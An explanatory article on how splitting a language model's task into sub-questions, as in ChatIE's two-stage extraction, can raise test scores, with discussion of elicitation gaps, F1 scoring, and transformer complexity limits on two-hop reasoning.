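# Why splitting a task into sub-questions can reveal language-model abilities that a single instruction hides

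## Prompts, sub-questions and what a test score measures

Decomposition means splitting a large language model's task into several sub-questions and combining their answers into a final answer. A model that fails a complicated task under a single instruction sometimes succeeds when given the same task as sub-questions, even though the model itself has not changed. This is useful to people who build software on these models, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because testers must decide what the failure and the success each show about the model.

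A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one short unit (a token) at a time. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, distinguishes the prompt from the prompt template, which is a text with a slot in it. For example, a template might contain an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a space for the tweet. Filling that space with a thousand different tweets produces a thousand prompts. Software often uses models in this way. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public code and found that information extraction, which means pulling specified facts out of a text, was among the four most common tasks. The prompts had an average of 2.28 constraints on the output, and nearly 14% had five or more.

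Suppose someone wants a table of every job appointment in a business article, with the person, the company and the post. A single prompt is one instruction that asks for the whole task in one model call, in this case the finished table. A decomposed version could first ask which people in the article are taking up a new job, and then ask which company has hired each person and for what post. This is staged prompting, a form of decomposition in which later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. Each step is a stage, usually one model call with its own prompt. ChatIE, an early extraction method, works in much the same way. Other tasks split into independent questions. For example, a user can ask separately whether a customer review complains about the price and whether it complains about the delivery, then combine the two answers with ordinary code.

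### A score belongs to a model and a way of asking

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers. To run one, an evaluator has to choose a prompt template, so the score depends on the template as well as the model. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* using HELM, a public benchmarking framework whose leaderboards typically give every model the same fixed prompt. They compared HELM's baseline scores for six models on seven benchmarks with scores from four other prompting methods. Picking the best method for each model raised average accuracy by about six percentage points and changed the ranking of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

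One of these benchmarks, MedCalc-Bench, asks the model to calculate a medical value from a patient's notes. Under HELM's prompt, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. Under the best prompt for each, they scored 34.7% and 35.3%, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points either way. The change of prompts removed o3 Mini's thirteen-point lead, which a reader of the original leaderboard would naturally have taken for a difference in ability. Most of the average gain across the study came from having the model write out its reasoning before answering, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Methods that also searched automatically for better examples and wording added a tenth of a point.

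Evaluators are unlikely to find one prompt that works well for every model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. The best templates for one model also did not carry over to others, even within the same model family. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not ensure that the wording suits them equally well.

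### Capability and elicitation

As early as September 2022, in *Techniques to improve reliability*, OpenAI warned developers using its GPT-3 models against concluding from one wrong answer to a simple logic question that a model cannot do simple logic. OpenAI described this as a common mistake that comes from believing a model's capabilities are fixed across all contexts. In the guide's example, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, the model answered 8. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, it halved the number twice and answered 4.

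OpenAI noted that one example could be luck, but the same phrase raised GPT-3's solve rate on a benchmark of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. An evaluator who tested GPT-3 only without the phrase would have reported that it could not do multi-step arithmetic. The phrase did not help with easy sums or common-sense questions.

These results call for two words where everyday speech makes do with one. Performance is the score under a given prompt. Capability is what a model can do under some suitable way of asking. If s(m, p) stands for the score of model m under way of asking p, and P for all the ways of asking that an evaluator is prepared to count, then

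capability of m = the largest s(m, p) for any p in P.

Elicitation means trying to get near that maximum through prompts, tools, worked examples or further training. The elicitation gap is the score under better elicitation minus the measured score. Decomposition is one of several elicitation techniques. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions prompts that encourage task decomposition alongside access to external tools and generating several answers to keep the best.

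This definition depends on what P includes, and researchers disagree about what it should include. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the limit at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and acknowledges that some further improvement will always be possible. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as an upper bound on the model's score. Such a bound is useful to know for a dangerous model, but it is hard to establish by trying prompts, because the best score found so far is only a lower bound. Philosophers also dispute what it takes for a model to have a capability. The working definition is adequate for measurement if evaluators state which ways of asking they tried.

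METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a model to act through tools such as a command line. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5%. The June 2023 release, in the same simple set-up, succeeded on 30%. METR's own improvements to prompts, tools and the choice among candidate actions raised this to 38%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, which changes the model itself. Splitting a task into sub-questions does not change the model, so any gain must come from abilities the model already had or from information in the sub-questions.

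Counting the best result from several wordings can also make the gap look too large. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports tests that gave models the same question in several wordings. It counts a question towards "latent" capability if any wording produces the right answer, and towards "reliable" capability only if every wording does. Latent capability was well above accuracy on the original wording. Some of that difference is probably real, but repeated attempts also reward guessing. A model that guesses independently among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five wordings. A better test fixes one way of asking in advance and applies it to fresh items. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government evaluators), tells evaluators to refine prompts on one set of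 items and report results on another. It ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### Ways of splitting a task

Decomposition methods differ in who writes the sub-questions, whether the model answers them in one call or several, and what context each call includes.

A person can write the sub-questions in advance, or the model can produce them when it meets the task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. When a person writes the plan, the model doesn't have to, results vary less, and the person can add checks for known weaknesses, but the same plan is applied to every input. A plan that the model writes can suit the particular question, though it may omit a necessary step or include an irrelevant one. Often a person writes the outline and the model fills in the detail. In everyday software,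 the person does most of the splitting. Basmov and colleagues found that 10.34% of the uses of prompting techniques they identified were decompositions spelled out in the prompt, while 0.56% were requests for the model to split the task. These figures probably understate how often tasks are split, because the collection lists each prompt separately, so a program that sends four simple prompts in a row is recorded as four simple prompts.

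The sub-questions can go to the model in one prompt or in several. An OpenAI guide illustrates the one-prompt form with a puzzle based on the board game Clue. Two of the five clues together established that Colonel Mustard was in the observatory with the candlestick, but when asked directly, the model answered that there was not enough information. Given a longer prompt with instructions to check the clues for relevance, combine the relevant ones and then choose an answer, it followed these steps in a single reply and chose correctly. It did make a mistake in the middle step, where it attributed the candlestick to both clues, though only one mentioned it. In the other form, a program sends each sub-question as a separate prompt. Selection-inference prompting, which the same guide describes, repeatedly alternates between two prompts. The first has the model pick out relevant facts from the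 text, and the second has it draw a conclusion from them. On two benchmarks that require long series of inferences, this did substantially better than step-by-step reasoning in one reply. As OpenAI pointed out, these benchmarks suited the method. Problems with fewer steps would probably show smaller gains.

When a task is split into several calls, the designer has to decide what information each call contains. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order, and every new call contains the list of sub-problems and the solutions so far. In selection-inference, one call selects facts and another draws a conclusion from them. Narrow inputs keep distractions away from the model, but if the selecting call misses a fact, the concluding call cannot recover it. In the business article, if a call contains only the name "Maria Lopez" and one sentence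 about her, the model cannot take into account the next paragraph, which reports her resignation.

Decomposition is easy to confuse with chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The juggler prompt produced a chain of thought. Yang and colleagues call this implicit decomposition because the steps reflect some of the problem's structure, although nobody has named any sub-problems. Schulhoff and colleagues list the two techniques in separate families. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, distinguishes them by whether the model works through its steps within one output, as in chain of thought, or has each solution added to the prompt before it starts the next sub-problem, as in decomposition. That rule would make the Clue prompt a chain of thought, which seems wrong because a person wrote its three steps.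 A more useful test is whether the sub-questions exist apart from the model's reasoning, so that someone could reword one without changing the others. Of the two prompts, only the Clue prompt passes this test, so it counts as decomposition even though it uses a single call.

If a staged method beats a single prompt that requires an immediate answer, the gain may come from the sub-questions or just from letting the model write more before it answers. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with a single prompt that also allows a chain of thought.

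Newer reasoning models write long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, because their developers trained them to. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model among the six that Aali and colleagues tested, gained the least from better prompts. Its score rose 2.3 points, compared with 12.6 for the small open model Qwen3 4B, but it also started highest, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, reports that the leading commercial models had settings for reasoning by May 2026. Yet among the papers on reasoning models that it examined, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Without that detail, a reader cannot tell whether a "single prompt" score came from a model that reasoned before answering.

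### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring an extraction task takes more than a percentage of right answers, because a model can list items that are not in the text or miss items that are. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model extracted.

Take the business article again, with invented numbers. It reports 10 appointments. A single prompt returns 8 entries, of which 6 are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

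F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67.

A staged version returns 12 entries, 9 of them correct. Precision is still 75%, but recall has risen to 90% and F1 to 0.82. The staged version improved only by finding appointments that the single prompt had missed, which we couldn't tell from F1 alone.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it penalizes a large gap between precision and recall. A model that returns only one entry out of ten, and gets it right, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of these is 55%, which overstates the model's performance, while F1 is 18%. Scores also depend on what the evaluator counts as correct. An entry with the right person and company but the wrong post is an error under strict matching and partly correct under looser rules.

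Which kind of error matters more depends on the use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may want high recall to avoid overlooking strong candidates and another may want high precision to screen out unqualified ones. Schulhoff and colleagues used a model to sort research papers for their survey and measured 89% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of 81%. About one in nine of the papers the model accepted did not belong in the survey, and it rejected a quarter of those that did.

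## An extraction task that failed in one prompt and worked in two stages

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Wei, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatIE*, tested whether the model could extract structured facts from ordinary text without any worked examples (zero-shot). On one large Chinese dataset, ChatGPT found 7.7% of the facts when they asked for everything in a single prompt, and 67.5% when they asked in two stages. The gains on most of their other datasets were much smaller, and the experiment's design makes it hard to say what caused them.

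### How ChatIE splits the task

ChatIE covers three kinds of extraction. Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each by type, such as person, place or organisation. Relation extraction means finding pairs of entities and the relation between them, written as a triple of subject, relation and object. Event extraction means identifying the type of event described in a sentence and the people, places and times involved. Each dataset has a fixed list of allowed types, from three entity types in one to 65 event types in another.

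In stage one, a program sends ChatGPT the sentence and the list of types, with a question about which types occur in the sentence. If the answer is none, the program stops. Otherwise it goes on to stage two, which uses question templates that Wei and colleagues wrote for each type. The program fills in the templates for the types found in stage one and sends the questions one after another in the same conversation. Some relations have what Wei and colleagues call a complex object, meaning one with several attributes, and these need further questions. A film's release, for example, might have a date and a place. The program sends these further questions in a chain, using earlier answers to build the next question, and then combines all the answers into one structured record.

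In one of the paper's examples, the singer Bono says that President Jacques Chirac of France spoke eloquently about supporting Africa, but that France has not yet provided the money. The expected output is one triple, (Jacques Chirac, person-nationality, France). When a single prompt listed 12 relations, four types of subject and five types of object, and asked for all the triples in the sentence, ChatGPT returned an empty list.

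In the staged version, the program gave ChatGPT the sentence and the same 12 relations, and asked which relations the sentence might contain. ChatGPT answered "person-nationality". The program then told ChatGPT that the two entities in that relation were a person and a country, and asked for a table with one column for each. ChatGPT filled in Jacques Chirac and France.

Wei and colleagues write the probability of extracting a triple as a product:

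p((s, r, o) | x, q) = p(r | x, q1) × p((s, o) | q2)

Here s, r and o are the subject, relation and object, x is the sentence, and q stands for the questions, where q1 is the stage-one question and q2 is the stage-two question for relation r. The second factor omits x because the conversation already contains the sentence. Complex objects add further factors. If, to use invented numbers, ChatGPT names the right relation 90% of the time and then finds the right pair 80% of the time, the staged method will produce the right triple 72% of the time.

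This formula is the chain rule of probability, and it does not explain why two stages work better than one. Splitting the task helps only because ChatGPT responds differently to the narrower questions. If its answers to the single prompt followed the same probabilities as its answers to the two questions, the split would make no difference.

### Where the average gain comes from

Wei and colleagues ran both versions on six datasets, using ChatGPT as it was before 9 February 2023. After other researchers reported that ChatGPT had got worse over the following months, Wei's team repeated the comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a fixed version available through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The table gives the F1 scores.

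| Dataset | Task and language | Chat, single | Chat, staged | Gain | API, single | API, staged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuIE2.0 | Relations, Chinese | 10.7 | 70.9 | 60.2 | 9.71 | 50.31 | 40.60 |
| NYT11-HRL | Relations, English | 7.4 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 6.61 | 20.48 | 13.87 |
| MSRA | Entities, Chinese | 53.7 | 55.8 | 2.1 | 45.48 | 56.30 | 10.82 |
| conllpp | Entities, English | 49.8 | 52.9 | 3.1 | 62.56 | 65.02 | 2.46 |
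| DuEE1.0 | Events, Chinese | 68.7 | 72.0 | 3.3 | 55.33 | 57.17 | 1.84 |
| ACE05 | Events, English | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 | 11.91 | 15.15 | 3.24 |
| Average | | 33.92 | 50.57 | 16.65 | 31.93 | 44.07 | 12.14 |

The headline result is an average gain of 16.65 points across six datasets with the chat version. The two relation-extraction datasets account for 90.3 of the 99.9 points gained in total. The average gain on the other four is only 2.4 points, so the headline figure is far too high an estimate of the benefit for entity recognition.

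With the API model, the average gain falls to 12.14 points, and about three-quarters of it comes from relation extraction. The gain on MSRA is five times the gain with the chat version. Wei and colleagues do not give margins of error, so the differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table deserve some caution.

On the relation datasets, precision and recall both improved. On DuIE2.0, precision rose from 17.8% to 74.6% and recall from 7.7% to 67.5%. With a single prompt, then, ChatGPT had missed most of the facts, and most of the few answers it gave were wrong. Results on conllpp were mixed. With the chat version, using two stages raised recall from 42.0% to 47.5% but slightly lowered precision. With the API model, it raised precision from 56.8% to 72.6% but lowered recall from 69.7% to 58.9%.

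The staged score of 37.5 on NYT11-HRL is probably too low, because the dataset's answer key is incomplete. For one sentence about a man's surviving family, the key contains only the fact that Paris is in France. ChatGPT also extracted where one of the daughters lived and which state Charleston is in, and the scoring treated both as errors. On DuIE2.0, the staged version just passed a model trained on the full set of labelled examples, which scored 70.5, although the best trained system reached 81.55. The staged version also beat the trained baseline on DuEE1.0, but so did the single prompt. On ACE05, both ways of prompting ChatGPT scored below 16, compared with 49.4 for the trained baseline.

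Wei and colleagues also tried the method on three other models, but did not say which dataset they used. F1 rose from 9.75 to 29.31 for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Two small open models gained much less, with ChatGLM2 rising from 19.60 to 22.01 and Llama 2 7B from 6.65 to 10.15. The method helped all four models they tested, but by very different amounts.

### What the experiment leaves open

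A weak baseline could explain some of the gain. Wei and colleagues tested five wordings of the stage-two question for entity recognition on 100 sentences, and F1 stayed between 43.77 and 45.12. They concluded that their method was robust to wording, but they did not run the same test on the single prompt. In all three of their printed examples, one for each task, the single prompt produced an empty answer. One of these sentences states plainly that Saddam Hussein killed over a million of his own citizens, yet ChatGPT found no event participants. Perhaps the prompt contained too many lists and instructions for it to handle at once, but the particular wording or output format may also have caused the failure. A different single prompt might have recovered some of these answers.

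The staged version also used more calls. If a sentence contains three types, ChatIE needs at least four calls, while the single-prompt baseline always uses one. Wei and colleagues did not let the baseline try again, check its answer or write a chain of thought.

*Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of separate calls, though on a different task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares putting the reasoning steps in one prompt with spreading the same steps over several. The separate prompts did better on five of six datasets, but they raised average F1 only from 0.813 to 0.825 and used nearly three times as many tokens. A plain prompt with no reasoning steps scored 0.811.

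The stage-two questions in ChatIE can also contain information that the single prompt lacks. In the Chirac example, the single prompt listed the possible types of subject and object but did not specify which types went with which relation. The stage-two template specified that the person-nationality relation links a person and a country. The printed stage-two prompts for entities and events add no such information. For instance, the single prompt for events already listed the roles for each type of event. Staging also helped least on these two tasks. This pattern only suggests that the added information mattered, because relation extraction is also harder in other ways. A triple, for instance, is correct only if all its parts fit together.

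This extra information matters most on DuIE2.0, where a triple counts as correct only if the types of its subject and object are also correct. If the Chinese templates follow the same pattern as the printed English one, they give the model part of the answer it is scored on.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation, at least for entity recognition. ChatGPT might have seen the test data during training, so Wei and colleagues replaced the names in 100 conllpp sentences with others of the same type. The staged method's F1 averaged 45.01 across three such versions, compared with 46.13 on the original sentences.

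### One question for each entity label

Later in 2023, Xie, Li and colleagues split entity recognition differently in *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*. Their method, Decomposed-QA, covers every label instead of filtering the labels first. It asks ChatGPT for all the people in the text, then all the places, and so on, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. This prevents ChatGPT from mistakenly ruling out a label at the start, but most of the questions may have no correct answer in the text.

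Using GPT-3.5, Xie and colleagues compared Decomposed-QA with a single prompt on seven datasets, and Decomposed-QA did better on all of them. The largest gains came on two sets of technical reports from nuclear power plants, where F1 rose from 27.85 to 36.57 and from 20.43 to 30.14. On the five general datasets, the average gain was 3.82 points, close to what ChatIE achieved on entities. Xie and colleagues suggest that splitting helps more with unfamiliar material because it is harder for ChatGPT. Question order may also have contributed to the larger gains. For the power-plant reports, they used an order written by experts, which had scored better in preliminary tests, while for the general datasets they let ChatGPT choose the order.

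They also included a control that ChatIE lacks. On four of the datasets, they sampled five answers to the single prompt and took a majority vote. This changed F1 by at most one point, and slightly lowered it on ACE05. Asking label by label raised F1 by 3.6 to 9.7 points on the same test items. Repeating one question five times is different from asking several questions, but the result suggests that extra calls alone would not have produced the gain.

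Xie and colleagues counted ChatGPT's errors on one Chinese dataset, OntoNotes 4. Decomposed-QA, which asks narrower questions, reduced the total from 585 to 530, mainly because ChatGPT reported 220 entities where the answer key had none, down from 334. But it also missed 41 entities, up from 23, and returned 36 names that did not appear in the text, up from 3.

The method also worked with two other models. On samples from ACE05, F1 rose from 14.03 to 23.88 for GPT-3 and from 9.07 to 15.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On a set of biomedical texts, their scores rose by 9.2 and 2.2 points, respectively.

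### Classifying legal text before extracting from it

*Classify First, and Then Extract* (Kwak, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied a two-stage design to wills from Tennessee and Idaho. GPT-3.5 first classified each passage by the events it contained, such as a bequest or the nomination of an executor. GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini then extracted the entities and events. The design resembles ChatIE's, except that the second model still had to extract everything at once from a prompt that listed every type. The classification only determined which worked examples went into that prompt. The paper compared this design with a "full prompt" that contained examples for all ten major categories of event.

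With five examples for each category, classifying first gave a higher F1 score in every comparison:

| Model and wills | Entities, full prompt | Entities, classify first | Events, full prompt | Events, classify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Tennessee | 72.99 | 76.40 | 63.34 | 67.02 |
| GPT-4, Idaho | 55.93 | 59.76 | 37.24 | 43.55 |
| GPT-4o mini, Tennessee | 75.53 | 77.05 | 68.30 | 70.67 |
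| GPT-4o mini, Idaho | 58.11 | 58.82 | 35.04 | 42.13 |

All the worked examples came from Tennessee wills. Idaho has different probate law, and its wills often include clauses that are rare in Tennessee, so both methods scored lower on Idaho wills.

With only one example for each category, the result reversed, and the full prompt did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Classifying first left an average of 1.43 examples in the extraction prompt, while the full prompt had ten. Kwak and colleagues found that the models sometimes got the output format wrong, probably because they had too few examples to learn it from. The method's benefit therefore depends on having enough relevant examples, and this result is not good evidence that models do better with narrower questions.

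Classification errors had little effect on extraction. GPT-3.5 classified the Tennessee wills with 96.7% accuracy and the Idaho wills with 93.2%. When Kwak and colleagues replaced its answers with the correct classifications, F1 in the five-example tests changed by less than two points in either direction. They also estimate that processing the input cost about one-seventh as much, though this includes only the text of the examples, not the classification call.

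### Comparisons on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated ChatIE's six-dataset comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *DiCoRe* (Parekh, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which studied event detection, the task of finding the word that signals an event and naming the event's type. *DiCoRe* compared a single prompt with a two-stage version that first identifies the event types and then finds the words that signal them. Under both methods, every model except OpenAI's also checked each prediction by answering a yes-or-no question. The table shows average F1 over six event-detection datasets, with and without chain-of-thought instructions.

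| Model | Single | Two stages | Single, chain of thought | Two stages, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.8 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8 | 22.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.4 | 19.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 29.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B (reasoning model) | 30.0 | 30.4 | – | – |
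| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B (reasoning model) | 23.3 | 27.0 | – | – |

These gains are all much smaller than ChatIE's on relation extraction. For Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, letting the model reason in a single prompt helped more than splitting the task, and splitting on top of that added 0.7 and 1.7 points respectively. A comparison without chain of thought would have shown a larger gain from splitting. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, benefited more from the split when it also wrote out its reasoning.

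As with ChatIE, the results varied by dataset. GPT-4o lost 2.9 points on average, but nearly all of the loss came from ACE, where F1 fell from 52.3 to 36.2 on a test set with only 71 events in 250 sentences. On the other five datasets, the two methods scored almost the same. Llama 3 70B gained most on MAVEN, which has 168 event types. Its score there rose from 14.2 to 21.6.

Parekh and colleagues also ran a version of ChatIE on the two Llama models. It used the same two questions as their two-stage method, but in one continuing conversation instead of separate calls. With Llama 3 70B, it scored 21.0, compared with 28.3 for separate calls and 25.8 for the single prompt. So the same two questions can score higher or lower than a single prompt, depending on what else is in the model's context.

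More recent models have done badly when asked about one label at a time. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared one prompt for all labels with a separate prompt for each label. Both methods come from *A Simple but Effective Approach to Improve Structured Language Model Output* (Li, Ramprasad and Zhang, 2024), where a second prompt tidies up each answer, so even the combined version takes two calls. On OntoNotes5, an entity dataset with 18 labels, the combined prompt scored much higher under strict matching: 68.8 against 21.0 with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 57.4 against 23.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 66.8 against 24.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

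This is consistent with ChatIE, because the separate prompts had no stage one to rule out irrelevant types. The average OntoNotes5 sample contains about one of the 18 types, so roughly 17 of the questions have no correct answer, and the model may report something false for each one. The number of types seems to matter. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, separate prompts also scored lower on OntoNotes5, but they scored higher, 73.0 to 61.2, on a dataset with only three types.

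Huang and colleagues built a larger system that first selects the relevant types, much as ChatIE does. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they removed this step from the part of the system that handles types separately. F1 under looser matching fell from 59.4 to 48.7 on a task that combines entities and relations, and by about one to three points on the other three tasks. On OntoNotes5, the full system beat the combined prompt with all three newer models, by 2.9 to 13.7 points under strict matching. These gains cannot be attributed to splitting the task alone, because the full system also checks its answers and uses a debate between separate model calls to settle conflicting labels.

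## Facts a model knows but cannot combine in one pass

A language model does a limited amount of step-by-step work before it writes each token, which is one reason splitting a task can help. For example, when asked separately, a model may correctly answer that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Lennon married Yoko Ono. It can still fail if it has to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" at once. If it first writes "John Lennon", the second step is usually easy. Researchers call this kind of question two-hop, and they call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

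In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. This dependence is a good explanation of why sub-questions beat an immediate answer, but a weaker explanation of why they sometimes also beat a single prompt that lets the model write out its reasoning.

### A fixed number of steps for each token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. The prompt enters at the bottom as a list of numbers for each token. Each layer gathers information from the tokens so far, transforms it and passes the result up, and the top layer produces the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. A layer can do many steps in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer.

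Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this creates a problem of order. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model looks up the performer of *Imagine* in layer 20 and Lennon's wife in layer 10. By the time it has found Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores whom he married. Once the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer on the next pass, and the model can look up his wife in layer 10.

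Writing intermediate tokens also lets a model do more work in sequence. A model with 80 layers that answers immediately can do at most 80 layers of work in sequence. If it writes ten tokens first, the longest possible sequence is 11 passes, or 880 layers. The extra tokens can be a chain of thought or an answer from an earlier stage that a program has copied into the next prompt. Both enter the model as text at the bottom layer, so on this account chain of thought and staged prompting help for the same reason.

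### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, makes these ideas precise. It often describes a computation as a circuit of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length, n. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

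Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and report that essentially all known results place transformers without intermediate steps inside TC0. This assumes a fixed number of layers and arithmetic precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the precision is also fixed, the limit drops to AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates.

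Some simple problems probably lie outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the examples of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links and simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state after each. This is not certain because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

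Intermediate steps remove this limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that for any polynomial T(n),

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

For inputs of length n, a constant-depth transformer that writes on the order of T(n) intermediate tokens can solve any problem that circuits with on the order of T(n) gates can solve. This holds with constant precision and internal vectors whose length grows with log n.

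The proof constructs a transformer that works through the circuit one gate at a time. At each step it fetches the values of the gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes that output as a token, which later steps can read. Li and colleagues stress that writing the token back as input matters because it resets the token's depth in the computation to zero.

The number of steps matters a good deal. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a transformer gains little if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and they could not identify a concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps it can solve exactly the problems in P. (The results for linear and polynomial steps assume a slightly idealised transformer.)

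The theory predicts that a method with one stage for each item in a list gains computational power as the list grows, because it gets more steps. But the first stage of ChatIE, the two-stage extraction method, writes only a few relation names, and a small, fixed number of extra tokens leaves a transformer inside TC0. Any benefit ChatIE gets from serial computation must therefore come from working around limits of the particular trained model, which the theorems do not describe.

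Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch. One task was equivalent to tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With one, they learned the task well. Because the chain of thought also gave the models more to learn from during training, the experiment included a control group that trained on the same intermediate results but could not write them down and read them back. These models still failed at the shuffling task. Shallow models in the control group did well at adding numbers modulo 7, a task that parallel computation handles easily, on inputs of moderate length.

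These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training will find that setting, and the construction by Li and colleagues allows different weights for every input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge for the field. The upper bounds apply only as inputs grow without end. A two-hop question needs only two lookups, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough layers to do both, so the TC0 bound cannot explain why a model fails to name Lennon's wife.

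### Measuring the compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. Among the combined questions whose component questions a model answers correctly, the gap is the share it still gets wrong. Suppose a model is given 100 two-hop questions. For 60 of them, it answers both component questions correctly, but it gets the combined question wrong in 24 of those 60, so the gap is 40%. The other 40 questions don't count because the model may lack a fact it needs.

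Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on 18 tasks. In one, the model receives a book title and must give the author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, it has to get from the title to John Boyne and from Boyne to 1971. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of the combined task and then the new title, and the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B, a small open model, failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose components it could answer separately.

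On a selection of four tasks, the gap shrank with model size, from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter version, but the instruction-trained 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than comparable models that answered immediately. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This fits the serial explanation, although o4-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning, and neither reasoning model eliminated the gap.

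A correct answer does not prove that a model went through both steps, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 3B was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite typically appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even when the year was right. The model seems to have gone straight from film to year. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared.

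### Facts learned separately

Real facts make it hard to tell reasoning from memory, since a web page may well mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore invented their facts. They generated 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with a chain of thought and immediately, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts.

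On those 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the bridge entity. Without a chain of thought, they scored no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a city picked at random from other test answers.

Layer order cannot fully explain the failure. If facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, accuracy stayed at chance.

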